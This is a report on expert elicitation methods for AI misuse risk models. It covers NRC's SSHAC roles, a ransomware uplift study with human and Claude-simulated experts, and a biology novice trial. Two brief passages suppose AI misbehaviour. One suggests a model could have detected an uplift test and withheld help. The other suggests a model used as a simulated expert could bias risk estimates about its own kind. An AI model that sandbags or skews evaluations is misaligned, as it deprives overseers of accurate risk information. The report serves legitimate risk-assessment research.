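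In the general version, the proponents estimate the quantities themselves, as well as arguing for models. They defend their estimates and may revise them after hearing the others. The integrators then combine the results. This is closer to asking experts for numbers and averaging them, although the experts discuss their estimates first.

The other change is that NRC asks for the center, body and range of the technical community's views, which is close to the 1997 wording it had replaced for hazard studies in 2012. It also quotes a warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. That warning is in tension with the request, because a panel could represent its profession's views perfectly and still estimate the quantity poorly.

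NRC recommends no method for weighting experts, and it lists whether weighting is acceptable at all as a question for future work. It regards equal weights as ideal for a balanced and unbiased panel, but thinks unequal weights are worth considering when some experts rely on only part of the evidence or the panel is unbalanced across technical fields.

The valve project had a similar problem because its questions required knowledge of several fields. The experts could skip questions outside their competence, but they answered most of them. Afterwards, they rated their own expertise in each field from 1 to 5. Neither the project team nor its reviewers thought this worked very well. The NRC advises finding experts who are comfortable with all the fields or, failing that, narrowing the problem until there are enough qualified people.

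*Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) reports a trial of the guidance on a much smaller task, which was to work out how analysts should estimate the time that plant operators need for an action and the time they have before something goes wrong. Six unpaid experts, four from the NRC and two from industry, met online for two and a half hours in July 2022. Each had about four minutes per question without interruption, and then the group discussed the answers and could change them. Two more experts answered by email, partly because they were so prominent that they might have influenced the others.

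The experts made only minor changes after hearing one another. Coles and colleagues conclude that the structure helped reduce bias, but they did not measure bias or use a comparison group. The trial also left out numerical estimates and participatory peer review, so it could not test those parts of the process. It produced useful advice, including a warning that the uncertainty in the available time had more sources than NRC's existing method accounted for.

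Before the meeting, one industry expert had worked out a scheme in which analysts would skip the detailed calculation when operators clearly had too little time or clearly had plenty, and save it for the cases in between. The other experts quickly adopted this idea and kept referring to it for the rest of the workshop. They may have recognised a good idea, or the first clear proposal may have shaped the later discussion. Written answers from each expert beforehand might have helped to tell which, but the organisers had not required them.

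## How do AI risk models consult experts today?

Murray and colleagues designed their method for several kinds of AI risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. For that test, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the attack in one of them, ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm. They used a language model in place of experts for the other eight.

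### From scenario to simulation

The method has six steps. The analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they chose nine, leaving out combinations that were unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to change much with AI.

Next the analysts break each scenario into the four factors of their risk equation, taking the attack steps from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then set the baseline from incident reports, government figures and security companies' data, and one specialist reviews each finished baseline model.

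The fourth step is to choose the evidence about AI. The team wanted benchmarks that current systems had not mastered and whose tasks it could rank by difficulty. It chose Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For Cybench, the difficulty of a task is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has no such reliable measure, so the team had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and then merged the rankings. A cybersecurity expert checked part of the result.

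The team picked five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard, and tied each factor in the risk model to one benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so anyone estimating how much AI helps a phishing gang has to extrapolate from hacking tasks.

In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift, and in the sixth, a simulation combines their answers. Each run uses the answers of one expert, chosen at random with equal probability. In an invented example, one expert gives an attacker a 30% chance of success at each of two stages of an attack, while another gives 90% at each. The attacker's chance of getting through both stages is 9% by the first expert's estimates and 81% by the second's, which average 45%. Averaging the experts' estimates at each stage first would give 60% twice, or 36% overall. Averaging first loses the information that the same expert gave the higher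 estimate at both stages.

### What the experts have to answer

For the fifth step, Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. In IDEA, experts make private estimates before and after a discussion, and only the second estimates count.

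Each answer consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 60%, limits of 45% and 80%, and a confidence of 70%. The analysts fit a curve that peaks near 60% and has about 70% of its area between the limits. The protocol lets experts choose their own confidence level to reduce overconfidence. An expert who finds it hard to imagine a true 90% range can give a narrower one and state a lower confidence.

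The range covers epistemic uncertainty about the factor but not the variation between attacks. The team warns that its method therefore probably underestimates total risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage.

The same experts estimate every factor. Murray and colleagues explain that estimating one factor often helps with the next. For example, experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous step succeeded, and an expert who has just thought about how the attacker got into the network can picture that situation more easily. Each expert also has to estimate every factor because each run of the simulation uses only one expert's estimates.

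This arrangement requires every panel member to have broad knowledge. A specialist in detecting intruders also has to estimate the number of gangs and the damage from an attack, and judge what can be inferred about an AI system from its ability to solve a certain puzzle. The method gives its experts background data, forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises.

### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

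Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They call this a convenience sample. The ransomware model had ten factors with five capability levels each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates per round, each with four numbers (200 in total), and give written reasons. The experts did both rounds in their own time. Between the rounds, they met for an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

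Some questions were hard because the experts had to give one probability for a step that may occur several times in an attack. For example, an attacker may have to gain higher access rights several times, and the second time may be easier because the first method still works. The experts had to combine these occasions in their heads, and the team accepts that this may have lowered the quality of the answers.

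The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far estimates of it can differ. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, and they may have been unsure what solving a very hard task would mean for real attacks.

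The team then checked whether experts far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as one might expect from people who know that equally informed colleagues disagree with them. The rank correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. This gives some indication of how the experts handled disagreement, but little of who was right. An expert with better evidence than everyone else would be far from the average, have a narrow range and score badly on this measure. Murray and colleagues note that all nine experts could be far from the truth.

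Two experts gave answers that looked like mistakes. One estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The other gave the same estimate for all five capability levels. In the NRC's control-room project, a lead integrator excluded an estimate because it answered the wrong question. The simulation samples all experts equally, so it does not reduce the weight of such an answer.

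Equal sampling also makes the mean sensitive to a single high estimate, as in Livermore's study in the 1980s. In the ransomware study, the mean of the human experts' distribution for total risk was above the 75th percentile. One expert with extremely high estimates could cause that, and so could several experts whose distributions had long upper tails.

### Simulated experts

Finding nine human experts for one risk model was difficult, so the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all nine risk models. The team wrote profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and had Claude answer as each of them. One profile in the methodology paper describes a specialist with a strong interest in stealth who leads a team that simulates attacks on large companies. The simulated experts answered only once, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

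On the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The simulated probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated panel's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each half the human figures, its total would be an eighth of the human panel's. In places, the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

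The comparison cannot show which panel was closer to the truth, but it does show that agreement on probabilities is not enough for simulated experts to replace human ones, because the quantities affect the result just as much. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because five profiles of one language model are not independent of each other. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although the team had told them that the imagined AI system could do both.

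In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, it reduced the harm. The simulated experts' reasons mention AI tools that mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction came from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the mean of the fitted distribution is:

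mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

In an invented example, the baseline number of attacks has a best guess of 200 and a range of 100 to 900, which gives a mean of 300. To account for AI, a simulated expert raises the best guess to 220 but gives a symmetric range of 150 to 290, so the mean falls to 220. The modelled effect of AI is therefore a 27% fall in attacks, even though the expert's best guess was 10% higher than the baseline.

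Murray and colleagues found this error by asking why the combined result was so odd. SSHAC studies include that kind of feedback while the integrators can still change the model. The team instead published the results with an explanation and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. The project needed thousands of estimates, and one cybersecurity expert had checked all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones.

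Participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues were divided about simulated experts. Some worried about the lack of evidence that simulated experts work, but there was also strong interest in testing them, because human experts are scarce and expensive. The paper warns of circularity, since the systems producing the estimates are the same kind of system whose danger is being estimated. A more capable system might recognise what the estimate is for and bias it. Policymakers may also distrust such estimates, however accurate they are.

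### Who did which job?

The table below lists the jobs in the ransomware study alongside the SSHAC roles that would normally do them. The comparison is an interpretation and does not come from Murray and colleagues.

| Job | Who did it | Closest SSHAC role |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and rank the benchmark tasks | The research team, with a language model and a partial check by one expert | Integrators, informed by resource experts |
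| Judge what a solved task implies about an AI system | The nine cybersecurity experts | Resource and proponent experts, then integrators |
| Supply facts about attacks and defences | The research team's background data and the nine experts | Resource experts |
| Argue for an estimate | The nine experts, each for their own | Proponent experts |
| Set the values | The nine experts, separately | Integrators |
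| Combine the values | A simulation with equal weights | Integrators, or a technical facilitator/integrator |
| Review the work | One cybersecurity expert for the baseline | Participatory peer review panel |

The nine experts were each a resource expert, a proponent and an evaluator. An expert who knew why antivirus software fails could explain it to the others at the workshop, argue for a number and then enter that number in the second round. The superforecasters questioned the experts' reasons, much as a facilitator does in a Level 4 study, but were not responsible for the result.

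The procedure has no separate role for a machine learning specialist who explains what a benchmark score does and doesn't show. The experts received the task descriptions and were told to infer an AI system's broader abilities from them. How well each expert did this depends on how much they knew about AI, but the final distribution weights them all equally.

Integrators are also missing. The research team built the model's structure, the experts estimated the uplift and a formula combined their estimates, so nobody had to weigh the nine experts' reasons and defend a single distribution. That may be sensible for a first attempt, and a formula at least doesn't favour any expert. But a user who doubts a number has only nine people's separate reasons to consult, and no team is responsible for the combined result.

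The review was the part furthest from SSHAC practice. As the team points out, a specialist who sees a finished baseline model may anchor on its values. Murray and colleagues tested this once. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, including the inflated execution figure, before sending them to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that a security specialist can catch wrong facts about security, but the test concerned attacks without AI, so it does not show that he would catch a misread benchmark.

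The cyber study suggests avoiding anchoring by having several experts build their own risk models and then work towards a consensus. This would cost more and be rather like a SSHAC study, though SSHAC experts need to agree only that the final distribution represents the evidence fairly.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) needed probabilities for an attack that takes over a company's whole network. They copied the ransomware panel's probability for each step, although the panel had never considered network takeovers and, as they acknowledge, the two attacks have different bottlenecks. When they varied the two steps that matter most for a network takeover, the attack's probability of success ranged from about 5% to 12%. They treat the copied values as placeholders and leave them out of their headline results, which use inputs they set themselves and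 call illustrative.

The benchmark levels in the cyber study also became outdated quickly. Its "state of the art" was an AI system that solved 55% of Cybench and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. By April 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was completing a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts. The experts in the study also gave estimates for higher capability levels, so they need not start again with every new system. But their quantitative estimates differed most at those levels.

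### What a biosecurity panel would need

Biosecurity risks are harder to estimate than cybersecurity risks because there are almost no past cases to count. Cybersecurity experts can start from breach reports and lists of known software flaws, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful ones at effectively zero. Biosecurity experts have to estimate how likely a hypothetical group would be to succeed at a step that nobody has been seen to attempt, with no later record to check the estimate against.

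Researchers do consult biosecurity experts, but in other ways. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues that drew on 130 interviews. About 76% of the experts expressed concern about the misuse of AI in biology, but a risk model cannot use concern as a probability. Anterola and colleagues consider a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND the closest match to the cyber study. RAND compared attack plans made with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable they were. But it scored whole plans rather than separate steps, and the language models it tested are long out of date.

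In their view, no published biosecurity elicitation yet covers the whole chain of an attack, gives a probability for each stage, starts from an explicit baseline and is accepted across AI companies. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act. SaferAI, where most of Murray's co-authors worked, leads the consortium's risk modelling.

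Anterola and colleagues say the panel for such a study should include biosecurity experts who can translate benchmark results into real-world uplift, specialists in biological weapons who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well the barriers at each stage hold. They also want training in calibration and a structured way of bringing out disagreement.

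This matches people to questions better than a panel of general experts does, since different stages of an attack have different obstacles. Planning requires mostly information, while other stages depend on materials, equipment or hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text. Most existing tests of AI systems concern the information obstacles. However, the list includes biosecurity experts to interpret benchmarks and does not mention machine learning specialists.

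Anthropic's trials, in which people work on biological tasks with and without Claude, show why that could matter. Anterola and colleagues report that the measured uplift was a factor of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, and that Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the decline could be due to chance, or Opus 4.6 could have detected the test and withheld help. A biologist can tell whether a protocol would work in the laboratory, but is poorly placed to judge which of these explanations is right.

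The panel's questions also depend on the structure of the model, which somebody has to settle first. If an attacker can complete a stage in several ways, the success probability is:

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)...

If a stage can succeed by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, its chance of success is 27%. Experts who think about only one route will answer 10%. Anterola and colleagues say that it is contested how far such routes can replace one another, and that the answer probably depends on the attacker.

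They also argue that AI help with planning may raise the overall probability only a little as long as the practical stages remain very hard. That is true in absolute terms, but the relative increase can be large. If AI raises the chance of good planning from 50% to 90%, and everything after that has a 0.1% chance of success, the overall probability rises from 0.05% to 0.09% and the expected harm rises by 80%. So a panel can't leave the early stages to rough guesses merely because the later ones are much harder.

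### Who should answer for the model?

Participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues discussed what to do while so few people understand both AI and a risk domain. One idea was to use superforecasters, who sometimes estimate as well as specialists. Participants doubted whether superforecasters would do as well on highly technical questions, such as how much a certain capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage of people with both kinds of knowledge to ease as practical knowledge of AI spreads.

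They also attribute the reliance on experts partly to the limits of current evaluations. Benchmarks measure how AI systems perform on simplified tasks, but risk models require estimates of what happens in the world, so experts have to infer one from the other. Better evaluations would reduce how much experts have to guess.

The workshop's discussion of responsibility was mostly about organisations. Some participants thought AI companies should produce at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators should then check, challenge or extend them with independent information. An organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Participants also wanted someone to track the assumptions behind each parameter, so that a new AI system or an unfamiliar kind of attack would prompt a revision.

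Their examples included insurers, product-testing laboratories and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the work of many independent research groups. They also saw a weakness in the panel, because governments have been able to push its consensus towards cautious estimates, and AI companies would have similar reasons to play down their own risks.

These proposals separate the people who build a model from those who check it, which SSHAC also does with its peer review panel. They don't specify how the builders should divide the work. An independent auditor could find that a company had followed its procedure even if that procedure let the same specialist supply the evidence, argue for a number and set it.

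Murray and colleagues cite nuclear risk assessment as a precedent for using expert judgment, probability ranges and simulation, and their references include a 2016 NRC white paper on expert elicitation. But to run the panel they chose IDEA, which gives all the experts the same role and which researchers have used in environmental risk assessment and political science.

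## How could separate roles estimate a node that needs two fields?

SSHAC's division of roles could also organise the people who estimate a joint node. The design here is this report's own proposal, not one from NRC, which wrote its guidelines for natural hazards, or from the researchers who model AI risk. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

One example of a joint node is the probability that a small criminal group gains control of a small firm's whole network in one attempt, given that the group has a foothold on one machine and can use a particular AI system.

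### Who would do what

| Role | From machine learning | From cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Resource experts | Staff who tested the AI system | Analysts who investigated real break-ins |
| Proponent experts | Authors of rival views on what the test scores mean | Specialists with rival views on what stops attackers |
| Integrators | Researchers who can weigh views they don't share | Specialists who can do the same |
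| Reviewers | At least one outsider | At least one outsider |

The testers would report what the AI system did and how they measured it, but not how dangerous it makes the criminal group. Anterola and colleagues consider the 32-step practice network the best public evidence of this kind. In the results they list, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and did not finish any of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten, and Mythos Preview finished six.

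A good resource expert would add that ten runs are very few. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only three successes. Every run also starts from the same entry point. Results depend, too, on how many tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) the testers allow. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

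Incident analysts would describe how far intruders got in past break-ins, what stopped them and which kinds of failed attempts are rarely recorded. They would leave it to others to judge how the AI system would likely affect those failures.

Proponents would argue about what the tests imply. One might say that a system able to finish the practice attack could do the same for a criminal who only typed in the request. Another might say that real networks are messier, and that a criminal with little skill wouldn't notice when the system went wrong. Anterola and colleagues caution that the practice network does not provide a direct estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

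In a small field, the person who ran a test may also hold the strongest view of what it means. NRC allows people to change roles during a study, as long as everyone present knows when they do. It reports that some integrators who temporarily argued for their own models revealed weaknesses in them, and sometimes proposed leaving them out of the study. NRC names no cases, but its account suggests that a project could manage with fewer people than the table implies.

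NRC considers it enough for the members of a team or panel to meet the requirements collectively, so the integrators do not each need to know both fields. This helps with joint nodes because few people know both AI and a risk domain. Each integrator would still have to learn enough about the other field to ask probing questions.

NRC also wants the team to include people from different organisations. The team's leader has to remove anyone who repeatedly fails to be impartial and will not or cannot change. Removing someone is easier if the project gives members its selection criteria when it recruits them, as NRC advises. An AI project could include willingness to criticise one's own benchmark among those criteria.

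The review panel needs both machine learning and security reviewers, because a reviewer from one field could hardly judge the other field's half of the node. NRC expects the panel's chair to keep out comments that reflect only a member's scientific curiosity. A reviewer may want to know how the AI system solved a certain step, but the answer belongs in the review only if it could affect the node.

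### One mixed team

In the simplest design, a single team with members from both fields hears all the experts and estimates the whole node. This design suits nodes where the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. In the earlier antivirus example, the security specialist could tell the researcher in one conversation what to measure.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also treats a node as one question, but asks only cybersecurity experts. As in the later ransomware study, the experts consider the hardest Cybench task that the AI system can solve. They then estimate the probability that a cybercrime group using the system will successfully develop and deploy malware. A mixed team would include machine learning researchers to explain what solving that task implies, and all its members would be responsible for the result.

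However, people can agree on a whole node for opposite reasons. Suppose that two members of the team make these estimates:

| | Machine learning researcher | Security specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI system gives useful help | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate with useful help | 20% | 50% |
| Success rate without it | 10% | 10% |
| Value of the node | 18% | 18% |

Both experts arrive at 18%, but they disagree about the chance of useful help and the success rate with it. If each is right about their own field, the chance of useful help is 80%, and the success rate is 50% with help and 10% without it. The node's probability is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%, more than twice the figure they agreed on.

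A careful leader would ask for reasons and probably find the problem. A team short of time might assume the matching answers meant it had finished. Members from one field may also make the opposite mistake and defer to the other, especially if the other has more people on the team or more prominent ones.

A mixed team's estimate is also hard to reuse. If the team records only the 18%, nobody can update it for a better AI system without asking the team again. For a system that was certain to help, one member in the example would answer 20% and the other 50%.

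### Two teams and an interface variable

The alternative is to split the node between two teams. One team provides an interface variable, a quantity defined in advance, and the other uses it as input. Seismic studies use magnitude this way, among other variables. Here, the variable would be the level of help an attacker gets in practice.

The machine learning team would estimate how likely each level of help is, given the test results. The security team would estimate the success rate at each level. The node follows from both:

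P(success | test results) = sum over levels of help of [P(level | test results) × P(success | level)]

The levels need definitions that both teams can apply. One option is to imagine ten practice networks on which this criminal group would get stuck without AI. "No help" could mean that the system gets the group through at most one of them, "partial help" two to five, and "substantial help" six or more. The project could then check the machine learning team's estimate by having people with similar skills attempt practice networks using the AI system.

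Another possible measure is money. Murray and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and colleagues look for attack steps that require at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measure how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Costs are easier to compare across attacks, but the security team would still have to judge how a cheaper step affects the chance of success.

With three levels of help, the teams might produce the following estimates:

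| Level of help | Probability, from the machine learning team | Success rate, from the security team | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Partial | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Substantial | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.20. Without AI the success rate would be 0.10, so the system doubles the group's chance.

Suppose another proponent reads the same test more sceptically and persuades the machine learning team that this reading is also defensible. This proponent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to no, partial and substantial help. With the same success rates, the estimate for the node is 0.06 + 0.054 + 0.04, or 0.154. If the team gives the original reading a weight of 0.6 and the sceptical one 0.4, the weighted mean is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.154, or about 0.18.

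The project should keep 0.20 and 0.154 as separate branches as well as reporting the mean. The difference between them is proportionally larger if the decision depends on uplift, because AI adds 0.10 to the success rate on the original reading and only 0.054 on the sceptical one.

### Which disagreement matters most?

The security team may have disputes of its own. Suppose its members can defend any success rate from 0.15 to 0.21 for partial help and from 0.30 to 0.50 for substantial help. The project can vary one input at a time and keep the others at their weighted values:

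| Disputed input | Lowest node value | Highest node value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test implies about help | 0.154 | 0.200 | 0.046 |
| Success rate with substantial help | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.032 |
| Success rate with partial help | 0.169 | 0.194 | 0.025 |

The dispute over what the test means matters most. The security team's dispute over substantial help spans 20 percentage points and would probably take up more of a meeting, but it has less effect because substantial help has a weighted probability of only 0.16. If the project can do one more piece of work, it should study how much the AI system helps people like these attackers rather than survey more break-ins.

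This ranking would change for a better AI system. If the probabilities of no, partial and substantial help were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the node's estimate would rise to 0.28. The dispute over substantial help would by itself change that estimate by 0.10, and the security team's work would be more urgent.

A higher estimate of the success rate without AI can raise the weighted node but lower the uplift. If the security team raised its estimate from 0.10 to 0.14 and left its other figures alone, the node would rise from about 0.18 to 0.20, while the uplift would fall from about 0.08 to 0.06 because the group would have done better without AI too. Project staff therefore have to know which of the two quantities their sponsor needs before they can say which disagreement matters.

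As in a seismic study, the teams could see only relative results at the start. NRC recommends showing integrators the actual values once they have a complete preliminary model, because the information is more useful then.

### What the probabilities mean

The two teams must also agree on what the 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 represent. They could represent variation between criminal groups (aleatory uncertainty in a seismic study), since some groups use the AI system better than others. They could also represent uncertainty about the system itself (epistemic uncertainty), since the system might help every group or none.

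For a single attempt, the node is 0.20 whether the probabilities describe variation between groups or uncertainty about the system. The difference matters when criminal groups make, say, 100 such attempts a year. If the probabilities describe variation between groups, about 20 attempts will succeed in a typical year. If they describe uncertainty about the system, the typical number is 10, 18 or 40, and nobody knows which. Someone who sets a safety limit might care a great deal about the one in five chance that it is 40.

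The level of help also has to carry over to the next step of the attack. Suppose that this step has the same three success rates. Multiplying the two nodes gives 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.04. But a group that gets substantial help with one step will probably get it with the next. If the level is always the same for both steps, the chance of getting through both is:

0.3 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.18² + 0.2 × 0.40² ≈ 0.051

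That is 28% higher, although neither team has changed its estimates. The gap would grow over a longer chain of steps, so the simulation should draw the level of help once for each attack instead of separately at every step.

### When an interface variable fails

The formula works only if the level of help captures everything about the AI system that affects success. Suppose one system provides substantial help by disguising hostile code and another does so by planning the attack. The security team might think the first gives a success rate of 0.55 and the second 0.25, and enter the average, 0.40. If the system under study is the one that disguises code, the node should be 0.23 instead of 0.20.

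The project can test the interface variable by asking the security team whether it would change its success rates if it knew which AI system had provided the help. If it would, the variable leaves something out. The project can add separate levels for different kinds of help, but the number of estimates grows quickly, since three levels for each of two kinds of help make nine combinations. If the machine learning team needs detailed security knowledge to tell the levels apart, a mixed team is the better choice.

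The definitions can also fail because the two teams use the same term differently. The machine learning team might count working attack code as substantial help, while the security team reserves the term for help that also gets past a firm's defences. If half of the 0.2 assigned to substantial help belongs under partial help, the node's estimate should be 0.178. Each team's figures would look fine on their own, as they do when two seismic teams use different magnitude scales.

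If firms use AI to detect intruders, the success rates depend on AI as well. The security team would have to say which defences it assumed and reconsider its estimates when firms adopt new ones.

The two designs combine quite well. Integrators from both fields could first meet to define the attacker, the AI system and the levels of help. They could then work separately and meet again to review the estimate calculated for the node and the main disagreements. One person would need to make sure the two halves fit together, as the project technical integrator does in a seismic study.

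This arrangement makes estimates easier to update. When a company releases a new AI system, the machine learning team can replace its three probabilities and keep the security team's success rates, as long as defences have not changed and the new system provides the same kinds of help. Projects that expect to estimate the same node many times would benefit most. For a single estimate, defining the interface may take longer than having a mixed team discuss the whole question.

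### A laboratory trial as evidence

A biosecurity node needs the same roles, and its best evidence may come from an experiment on people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The trial is real, but its use in a study with separate roles is part of the proposal, as are the weights below.

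One of the trial's researchers, acting as a resource expert, would first describe its design. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet without language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

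In the main result, four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. On one of these tasks, growing cells, 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without, which was just short of significant. The language model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

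Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A resource expert should explain that this figure applies to one task. Applying it to each of three tasks in a row would multiply the overall chance of success by 2.9, but the same analysis put the ratio for the central sequence at 1.32.

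So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The language models were from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced AI.

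The resource expert would also disclose that two of the trial's funders each had a representative on its advisory board. The funders had some say in the design but no authority over it.

### What the trial implies for newer models

One proponent could then argue that hands-on skill limits novices more than information does, so better language models would change little. The trial offers some support for this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more did not do better on the cell-growing task.

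An opposing proponent could argue that the trial understates what newer systems can do. On one task, the 2025 models often gave wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues say that newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. Many participants also made limited use of the models. In the language model group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture of an experiment can help a model diagnose what went wrong. People with more practice might get more help from the same system.

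Hong and colleagues raise both explanations and say both could be true. The integrators would have to decide how far each applies to the AI system. Their interface variable could be the factor by which AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a demanding laboratory task. The trial measures this factor in people, whereas the practice network only measures what an AI system can do by itself.

Suppose the integrators settle on three branches for a newer system:

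| Position | Factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on skill still prevents any gain | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| The gain is about what the pooled analysis suggested | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Better models and more practised users gain much more | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The weighted mean is 1.76, and the last branch accounts for just over half of it. If the integrators gave that branch a weight of 0.1 and scaled up the others, the mean would fall to about 1.4. The trial cannot determine that weight, because its participants did not use the newer system. The branch's factor of 3 lies above the trial's 95% range, but that range covers only mid-2025 models. Excluding the branch on that basis would be a mistake, as would treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that the factor is 1.

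More evidence could narrow the dispute. The researchers kept the participants' conversations with the models, so a contractor could put the same questions to a newer system and count how many of the old errors it still makes. The contractor could then present the results as a resource expert, as NRC's guidelines allow. The results would show whether the information had improved, but not whether novices could use it. A new trial would test both but take much longer.

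The biosecurity integrators would still have to judge what success at these tasks implies for a real group, including the parts that the trial left out. Murray and colleagues describe estimates of a similar form by Righetti and by Halstead and Righetti, who asked how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI increased the number of science students able to make a dangerous virus by a given amount. The result of a trial can be used as an input to such an estimate.

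The trial also allows a rare comparison of experts' estimates with an outcome. In a companion survey, subject specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the central tasks without language models and 27% with them. The second figure implies that about 21 people with language models would succeed, but only four did. The predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two rates is still within the trial's margin of error, so the experts may have been right about uplift. However, they clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, and a risk model using their predictions would have carried that error into its estimate of harm.

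This is a reason to have the integrators hear the trial's results before they set any values, and to let them decline to give a number. Anterola and colleagues declined to give one for their biological threshold because they thought the evidence was too thin to support it.

### A reduced version for a small project

A project with two or three staff could not run three workshops. It could instead adapt Level 2, which relies on interviews, and state which of NRC's requirements it leaves out. The work could go as follows:

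1. Two or three integrators, with at least one from each field, write a page that defines the attacker, the AI system, the date and the levels of help. Two outside reviewers, one from each field, comment on it before the interviews begin.
2. The integrators interview about six people: a tester, an incident analyst or laboratory researcher, and two proponents with opposing views in each field. Each person confirms the written account of the interview.
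3. Each integrator privately estimates both halves of the node. They then compare their reasons and agree on branches and weights.
4. They calculate the node, vary each input and show the reviewers the result. They spend the remaining time on whichever disagreement matters most.
5. They fix the final values, and the reviewers write a short letter on whether the procedure and the reasons were adequate.

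The private estimates in the third step do not come from Level 2. They would show cases like the one above, in which two people give the same answer for opposite reasons. With only one integrator from each field, they would also show how far each half depends on a single person. Each field's reviewer would then have to question that field's half especially hard.

The main drawback is that the proponents never hear one another. A joint call of two or three hours would partly fix this. The NRC lists a combined workshop for resource and proponent experts as one way to strengthen a Level 2 study, and the call would be a small version of that workshop.

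As in a seismic study, the record should include what the integrators rejected. It should also tell users what the results are good for. For the cyber node, a record of a few pages could hold the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | The chance that one attempt by a small criminal group with a foothold gives it control of a small firm's network, using a named version of an AI system on a stated date |
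| Levels of help | The three definitions, and the defences that the security integrators assumed |
| People | Who filled each role, when anyone changed roles, and any interests they had in the result |
| Evidence | Everything the integrators considered, how much they relied on it, and the confirmed interview notes |
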